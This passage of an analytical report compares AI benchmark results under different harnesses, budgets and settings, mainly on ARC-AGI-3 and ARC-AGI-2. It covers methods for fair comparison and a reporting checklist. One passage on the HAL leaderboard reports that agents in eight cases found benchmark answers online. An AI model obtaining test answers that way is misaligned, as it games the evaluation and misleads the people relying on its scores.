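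| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter raised the score by 61.5 points without reasoning, compared with 36 points at maximum effort. Retained reasoning can't easily explain the gain without reasoning, because the model had no private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain probably came from compaction, or from keeping more of what the model wrote openly.

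Surprisingly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. The 18-point gap is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. With reasoning turned off, the model may work through the problem in the visible part of its answer, which can become a note, while at low effort its reasoning is hidden and the result is lost. ARC Prize could check this by comparing the notes from the two runs.

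With the adapter, the cost falls at every step up in effort, which is also surprising because more reasoning normally costs more. This is probably because a model that reasons more needs fewer moves, and every move requires another request that includes the history. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A request with 100,000 tokens of history therefore costs $1 before any output, unless the provider discounts repeated text. Avoiding 100 such requests would save $100, enough for two million tokens of extra reasoning.

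ARC Prize also reports that the adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens on games that Astra solved with both harnesses. This comparison covers 167 of 480 possible cases (80 public and semi-private games, each at six effort levels). These cases were presumably easier than average, so the gains on harder games may be different.

### Twelve runs over the spending limit

All twelve Astra runs cost more than ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run, for a total of about $358,500. ARC Prize's testing policy refers to the Astra results, but neither the policy nor the leaderboard's note about the limit mentions an exception for them.

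Testing an earlier model, Opus 4.8, had already exceeded the $10,000 limit. ARC Prize reported this in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and said it would set a firm maximum for each game from then on. Divided evenly, the limit allows $182 per game, but Astra's runs averaged between $315 and $905 per game. If ARC Prize enforced the maximum when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July and waived it for Astra in September, some of Astra's lead over Sol comes from a larger budget.

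The same announcement reports that ARC Prize had reworded the Standard harness's prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. It did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. Two scores from the Standard harness may therefore come from different prompts. The ranking probably didn't change much, since all six models had scored below Opus 4.8's 1.5%, but nobody knows how much the new prompt would have helped them.

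### The wrong pair of numbers

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. Many news reports compared this with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

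| | Standard harness, semi-private games | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9%, on semi-private games |

Astra's 99.9% is 13 times Sol's 7.8%, but in the like-for-like comparison Astra's score is 8 times as high. Astra was a big improvement either way. The scores in the right-hand column also differ by about 60 points, although the games were different. Running Sol with the adapter on the semi-private games would give a second fair comparison, but ARC Prize has not published such a run.

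A similar mix-up had favoured Sol in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private games with the Standard harness. On the same games with the same harness, Opus 5 led by 30.2% to 7.8%. These figures don't show which model would have led if each had used its own provider's settings.

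ARC Prize's results page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness, so a reader could easily credit the whole jump between two scores to a better model. Sol's 7.78% appears in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%. The page also lists Opus 5 at 30.16%, its successor Opus 5.5 with no score, and then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

### Harnesses from other builders

Other companies and researchers have built harnesses that do much more than preserve a model's reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's program generates possible solutions, checks them, and uses the feedback to improve them, which ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. ARC Prize verified that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, so the method isn't tied to one model.

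Poetiq later reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The new score came from a different model on the public tasks, and Poetiq had also changed the prompt and the code, so the 21-point increase doesn't measure how much its program improved.

For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a coding agent it had developed for work such as speeding up programs for graphics chips. AVO has a persistent memory outside the context window. It also has a supervisor, which can steer the main agent towards another strategy when it gets stuck. With AVO, Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions.

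NVIDIA's subtitle describes this as a rise from "a 30% model baseline to 100%". NVIDIA rightly warns that the two numbers don't measure AVO's contribution, because ARC Prize got 30.2% on the semi-private games at high effort, while NVIDIA used the public games and a different effort setting. To measure AVO's effect, someone would have to run Opus 5 on the public games in the Standard harness at NVIDIA's effort setting. The gain would probably still be large, but there's no reason to expect exactly 70 points.

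Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result with Opus 5 and publishes the code. After each move, the harness adds the board to a log file. Opus 5 can search this log, so the game's history no longer has to fit into the context window. It can also write Python scripts to analyse the log, and it wrote 734 of them over 25 games. Faisal reports that a paper by Alexis Fox and colleagues on the same idea won first place in the 2026 paper competition.

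ARC Prize also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, the research system on which the Strands harness is based. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then others to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

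Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. Because Zeng and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, there are scores for one model on the same 25 public games with three harnesses:

| Harness | What it keeps between moves | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
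| OpenAI's version | Private reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Schema | A tested program of the game's rules | 95.35% |

Zeng and colleagues reran the low-scoring games and kept the better results, as they did with Claude models. This inflates Schema's score somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 57-point gap between Schema and OpenAI's harness. The table is good evidence that Sol could play these games far better with the right software than its official score suggested.

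### General tools and knowledge of the games

A harness that does well on the public games may do much worse on new ones, depending on how much its builders knew about the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet's rule for official tests excludes harnesses custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose API settings that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use.

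Retained reasoning and compaction clearly pass this test, since OpenAI uses them in its own products. AVO and Strands are harder to classify. Both began as general tools, but NVIDIA had to build an interface to the games and took several parts of it from VISTA, an earlier ARC-AGI-3 harness. The code in the Strands post loads tools from PRO-LONG and tells the model to write its moves in the benchmark's format, although Strands describes its software as the same minimal harness that developers use every day. This is mild help compared with knowing the rules of a particular game.

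Schema relies on a stronger assumption, that a program can capture the rules of the game exactly. That suits ARC-AGI-3, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Schema would probably do worse on tasks with chance events or other people, so its score is weaker evidence about such tasks than a similar score from a more general harness.

Bedi (2026), in *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, went much further by giving a model knowledge of the games themselves. An agent that used GPT-5.6 scored 100% on the public games and wrote manuals for them. With those manuals, the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42%. This shows that a cheap model can make good use of what another model has learned, but not how well Gemini would work out an unfamiliar game without a manual.

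Builders can also fit a harness to the public games by keeping whichever changes raise the score. Someone reading the code can find a stored solution but not this kind of tuning, which a run on withheld games could reveal. The near-perfect scores of AVO, Strands and Schema all come from the 25 public games.

### The dispute over neutral harnesses

ARC Prize argues that giving every model the same minimal interface, as the Standard harness does, makes it easier to credit a difference in score to the models. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The harness provides all the information needed, but the model has to decide what to write down. Astra did this well, with unusually compact notes such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state.

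OpenAI replies that it trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and that customers use them this way. A harness that removes this reasoning tests a model under conditions it was not designed for. The same interface can therefore be harder for one model than for another.

People also disagreed about whether the interface had been equal in practice. According to The Decoder, the question was whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. Chollet said ARC Prize had discussed compaction with OpenAI at length and welcomed its findings. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

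The December 2026 results show how much the choice matters. The Standard scores below are from Faisal's report on ARC Prize's announcement, and the adapter scores are from ARC Prize's results page. That page doesn't list the harness for Fable 5.2, but the score is so far above the model's Standard result that it almost certainly came from the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
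|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable leads with the Standard harness and Astra leads with the adapter. The adapter scores barely separate the models because they are all close to 100% and differ by at most 2.5 points, little more than one game out of 55. The Standard scores differ by up to 31 points. Fable's 11-point lead over Astra there is slightly less than two standard errors if each game counts as all or nothing. Partial scores make the error smaller, so the lead is probably real. The Standard harness is still useful for telling these models apart, even if it handicaps some of them.

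It is less clear what the Standard harness measures. Argon's 97.5% shows that it can work out the games, so its much lower Standard score must come mostly from losing its reasoning between moves. Fable may be better at choosing what to write down, or Anthropic may have trained it in a way that happens to suit the Standard harness. If keeping good notes is part of the ability being tested, Argon's lower score is fair. For a customer whose software already keeps the reasoning, the 31-point gap is little help in choosing which model to buy.

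ARC Prize's policy is to give people and AI systems the same test as far as possible, but neither harness fully does this. Human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, which is a good argument for retaining a model's reasoning. But they had no exact record of dozens of earlier grids to consult, which even the Standard harness provides to a model.

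## Which comparisons can still be made, and how

Two systems tested under different conditions can still be compared. A tester with access to both can retest them under the same conditions, and a reader who has only the published scores can sometimes show that the different conditions don't change the conclusion.

### Changing one condition at a time

The most reliable method is to repeat a test and change only one thing. For example, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the same games with two different harnesses, so the 36-point difference in scores was due to the harness, apart from chance variation.

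But that figure holds only at maximum effort. With reasoning turned off, the same change of harness added 61.5 points. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found a similar interaction between model and harness in tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models with SeeAct. Testing only with BrowserUse would have favoured Claude, even though the conditions were the same for every model.

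Testing every combination would expose such interactions but is expensive. Six conditions with two settings each have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, while changing them one at a time from a common starting point takes seven runs. At $30,000 per run, roughly the average for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, seven runs cost $210,000 and 64 cost $1.9 million. A sensible compromise is to test combinations of only the conditions most likely to interact, such as harness and effort. Outsiders can't vary the training of API models.

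### Higher scores at lower cost

One system dominates another if it scores at least as high and costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. Take four imaginary systems:

| System | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 20% |
| B | $3 | 35% |
| C | $5 | 60% |
| D | $6 | 50% |

C dominates D. Among A, B and C, a higher score always costs more, so none dominates another, and the choice depends on the buyer's budget. Economists call these undominated options the Pareto frontier. But a buyer could also send a random half of the tasks to A and the rest to C, and expect to score 40% at $3 per task. This mixture beats B, so Kapoor and colleagues include such mixtures when they draw the frontier.

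For models with several effort settings, the comparison has to cover score and cost across all the settings. Astra's two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 are an unusually clear case, because every run with the Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than every run with the Standard harness. Often neither option is better on both measures. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

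Many options can still be ruled out because another dominates them, meaning it is better on accuracy or cost and no worse on the other. When Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, on average fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's accuracy-cost frontier, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark. The result depends on how cost is measured. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three benchmarks when they measured cost in tokens, but for only one when they measured it in dollars. Because prices change, a claim that one option dominates another in dollars also needs a date.

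Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on the testing firm's combined index, at roughly 15% of the cost per task. A buyer whose work resembles the index's tests has good reason to choose Sol, even if any small difference in score is due to chance.

### Giving every model the same training

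Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had shown that different amounts of practice distort rankings. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned their remedy into a general way of comparing models. They used 61 open-weight models with up to 14 billion weights, and 24 benchmarks that each came with at least 1,000 training examples. For each benchmark, they:

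1. fine-tuned every model on the same examples, up to 50,000 of them, for five passes;
2. repeated this with three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set;
3. scored that version on the test questions.

This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. The researchers then measured how well the benchmarks agreed using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about 24% of model pairs before and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

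To check whether heavy fine-tuning creates its own ranking of models, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the results before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (τ = 0.78). This suggests that the differences between the models existed before fine-tuning. Some of the agreement probably comes from the wide range of sizes, since a model with 14 billion weights will nearly always beat one with 70 million after equal training. The results are weaker evidence about two models of similar size.

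The method measures what a model can do after adaptation, which is useful to someone choosing a model to fine-tune, but it doesn't measure how the model performs as released. It also needs training data, which many newer benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids that requirement by using reinforcement learning at test time, and reports similar gains in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks.

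Neither method works on a model that its provider doesn't let outsiders train. Zhang and colleagues consider this the provider's problem, but it means that researchers can't compare NVARC's system with Gemini by giving both the same training. They could compare two open-weight models this way on ARC-AGI-2, which has 1,000 public training tasks.

### Winning with a handicap

A reader can sometimes compare two systems that were tested under unequal conditions. If system A had less compute, less relevant training and harder questions than system B, and still scored higher by more than chance would explain, then A is better at those tasks, because equal conditions would have widened its lead.

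On HumanEval, for example, the largest Codex model did about as well with one try per problem as GPT-J did with 100. Extra tries can't lower pass@k, so this alone is good evidence that Codex was better at programming.

The argument works only if the reader knows which system each difference favoured, and a larger computing budget isn't always an advantage. When Kapoor and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. Extra votes can also lower a score.

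Comparing systems tested under different conditions also requires all the differences to favour the same system. CompressARC, which is not trained before the test, scored 20% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, while GPT-4o scored 9% with a plain prompt. GPT-4o had the advantage of prior training, but CompressARC probably used far more computation on each puzzle, so the scores don't show which system would do better under equal conditions.

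### Linking many benchmarks

Two models often have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by placing them on one scale. As Epoch AI's *Overview* explains, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability (its ECI) and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. Its *Methodology* lists ARC-AGI and WeirdML with the same difficulty, 145.4, but with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. If one model scored 72% on ARC-AGI and another scored 49% on WeirdML, the best guess is that their ECIs are about 150 and 145, so that the first is about five points more capable. This comparison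 is possible because other models were tested on both benchmarks. In practice one score is too little to go on, so Epoch requires at least four between 10% and 90%.

The index removes the problem of different question sets and reduces the effect of luck on any one test. It also still works when some benchmarks have become too easy. By the formula, a model with an index score of 166 should get about 99% on ARC-AGI, so its position on the index has to be based on harder benchmarks.

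*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used consistent settings, but those from outside sources generally weren't produced with the same harness for every model. Averaging reduces the resulting errors if they favour different models on different benchmarks, but it doesn't correct for a company training its models for benchmarks in general. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the proprietary ones than they are.

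A model with a higher overall score than another can still score lower in a particular area. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 overall, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds data, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again, and only scores from the same date are comparable.

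The index is of little use for assessing a specialised solver like NVARC's, which lacks scores on enough benchmarks to qualify. A high rank also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Testing every agent the same way

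Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs the tests itself instead of combining other people's results. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, using the same harnesses for all models on a given benchmark and recording all token use and costs. Before HAL, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models with the same harness.

Accuracy alone can be misleading because it leaves out cost. On the web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. The saved logs also contained evidence of contamination that wasn't visible in the scores. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online. The harness supplied with a customer-service benchmark had real test questions in its prompt, so the team discarded its results.

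HAL's scores still depend on which harness is used. According to Princeton University's *HAL* website, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research papers, with an updated harness that uses Anthropic's Claude Code. After correcting some grading errors by hand, the team declared the benchmark solved. The original harness gave every model the same conditions, but its scores badly understated what Opus could do.

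Standard software can also repeat the same error across evaluations. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited HAL and another leaderboard, tau2-bench, using only their published files. In one case, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline tasks that involved a database. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, so about half its attempts counted as failures without being graded. Grading those attempts by the benchmark's own rule closed the gap. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors Liu found in their leaderboard.

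HAL has grown to 26,597 runs but has paused adding new models. Princeton University's newer *HAL Reliability Evaluation* page compares pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of at least one success in five tries, but only a 33% chance of five successes. The evaluation finds a substantial gap for every model, which matters to a buyer who needs the job done correctly every time.

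### Seven ARC entries

The table describes seven real entries. The first three are on ARC-AGI-1 and the other four on ARC-AGI-2.

| Entry | Score | Question set | Budget | Sampling | ARC training | Harness | Verified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 53.5% | Private | About $10 in total | Search over rotated versions | Before and during the test | Own, offline | Kaggle contest |
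| Berman, 2024 | 53.6% | Semi-private | Up to $10,000 in total | Up to 500 programs per task | Claude's is undisclosed | Program search | ARC Prize |
| o3 preview, 2024 | 75.7% | Semi-private | $2,680 in total | 6 samples per task | 300 public tasks | Undisclosed selection | ARC Prize |
| NVARC, 2025 | 24.03% | Private | $0.20 per task | Search over 16 versions | Before and during the test | Own, offline | Kaggle contest |
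| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | 31% | Semi-private | $0.81 per task | No added search | Undisclosed | Minimal | ARC Prize |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | 54% | Semi-private | $31 per task | Many calls with feedback | Undisclosed | Refinement loop | ARC Prize |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2026 | 61.4% | Semi-private | $0.04 per task | No added search | Undisclosed | Minimal | ARC Prize |

These numbers can't rank an ARC-AGI-1 entry against an ARC-AGI-2 entry, because the second benchmark is much harder. That leaves nine pairs:

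| Pair | Can they be ordered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects and Berman | No | The tasks differ, and budget and training favour opposite sides |
| The ARChitects and o3 | Only on what is achievable | o3 reached a higher score with about 270 times the money |
| Berman and o3 | Yes, on what is achievable for $10,000 | Same tasks and limit, and a gap of 22 points |
| NVARC and Gemini | No | A 7-point gap on different tasks could be luck, and NVARC cost less |
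| NVARC and Poetiq | Only on what is achievable | Poetiq reached a much higher score at 155 times the cost |
| NVARC and DeepSeek | Yes, for a buyer | DeepSeek scored 37 points higher at a fifth of the cost |
| Gemini and Poetiq | Yes, on method | Same model and tasks, so the 23 points come from Poetiq's program and its extra computing |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Yes, for a buyer | DeepSeek scored twice as high at a twentieth of the cost |
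| Poetiq and DeepSeek | Yes, for a buyer | The 7-point lead could be luck, but the price difference isn't |

None of the pairs shows which model is more capable in general. The comparison between Gemini and DeepSeek comes closest because ARC Prize tested both in the same way, but DeepSeek's model is eight months newer and may have been trained more on ARC-like puzzles.

The ARChitects, in the contest, and Berman, on the public leaderboard, finished a tenth of a point apart, although the leaderboard's spending limit was about 1,000 times the contest's. Scoring about the same on so much less money doesn't show that the ARChitects had the better method, because they had trained their model on ARC tasks and nobody knows whether their private questions were easier. A change of questions can reverse a close ranking. ARC Prize lists Berman 6 points ahead of the MIT and Cornell team on the semi-private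 tasks, but 4 points behind it on the public ones (58.5% to 62.8%).

An inexpensive test could settle much of this. The ARChitects published their code, so anyone could run it on the 400 public evaluation tasks and compare the score with Berman's 58.5%, as long as the model hadn't trained on those tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Readers could then see which system solves more of the same tasks and use the budgets to compare their costs.

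### Are large gaps safe?

A practical reader may object that all this matters only for close scores, and that a gap of 30 or 50 points must mean something. Test conditions have produced gaps of that size by themselves:

| What changed | Effect on the score | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 82 points | GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Amount of reasoning | 41 points | Qwen3.8-27B on ARC-AGI-2 |
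| Treatment of refused questions | 38 points | Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond |
| Question set | 22 points | icecuber on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Practice at the type of task | 19 points on average | Newer and older models on GSM8K |
| Voting over 64 answers | 16 points | Grok 3 on AIME |
| 172 times as much computing | 12 points | o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 |

Software errors can change scores just as much. Liu describes a check that misread four results files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error message.

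The objection is still partly right, because only conditions that differ can explain a gap. GPT-6 Astra's 55-point lead over Sol in the Standard harness is probably too large to be explained by a bigger budget. The 92-point lead in news reports is less informative because it includes a change of harness, which raised Astra's own score by 45 points at the same effort. Readers can list what differed and check how much each difference has changed scores in similar tests. Adding these effects together gives only a rough estimate, because they interact.

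### What a reported score should state

Missing details can leave even a simple disagreement unresolved. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch suspects different settings, but testers often don't publish the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. ARC Prize asks people who publish unverified ARC scores to state which data they used, how they tested, and that ARC Prize did not verify the result. A fuller report would give:

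- the exact model version, the test date and the reasoning effort;
- the benchmark version, the question set and the number of questions;
- the number of answers sampled per question, and the rule for choosing which to submit;
- the total tokens and cost, with the price per token and its date;
- any known training on the benchmark's tasks or on similar ones, including "unknown" where that is the truth;
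- the harness, with its code, prompt, temperature and tools;
- the grader's version, the share of attempts it graded, and how it counted refusals and missing answers;
- the number of runs, the standard error, and whether the score is the best of several;
- who ran the test, and who could see the questions beforehand.
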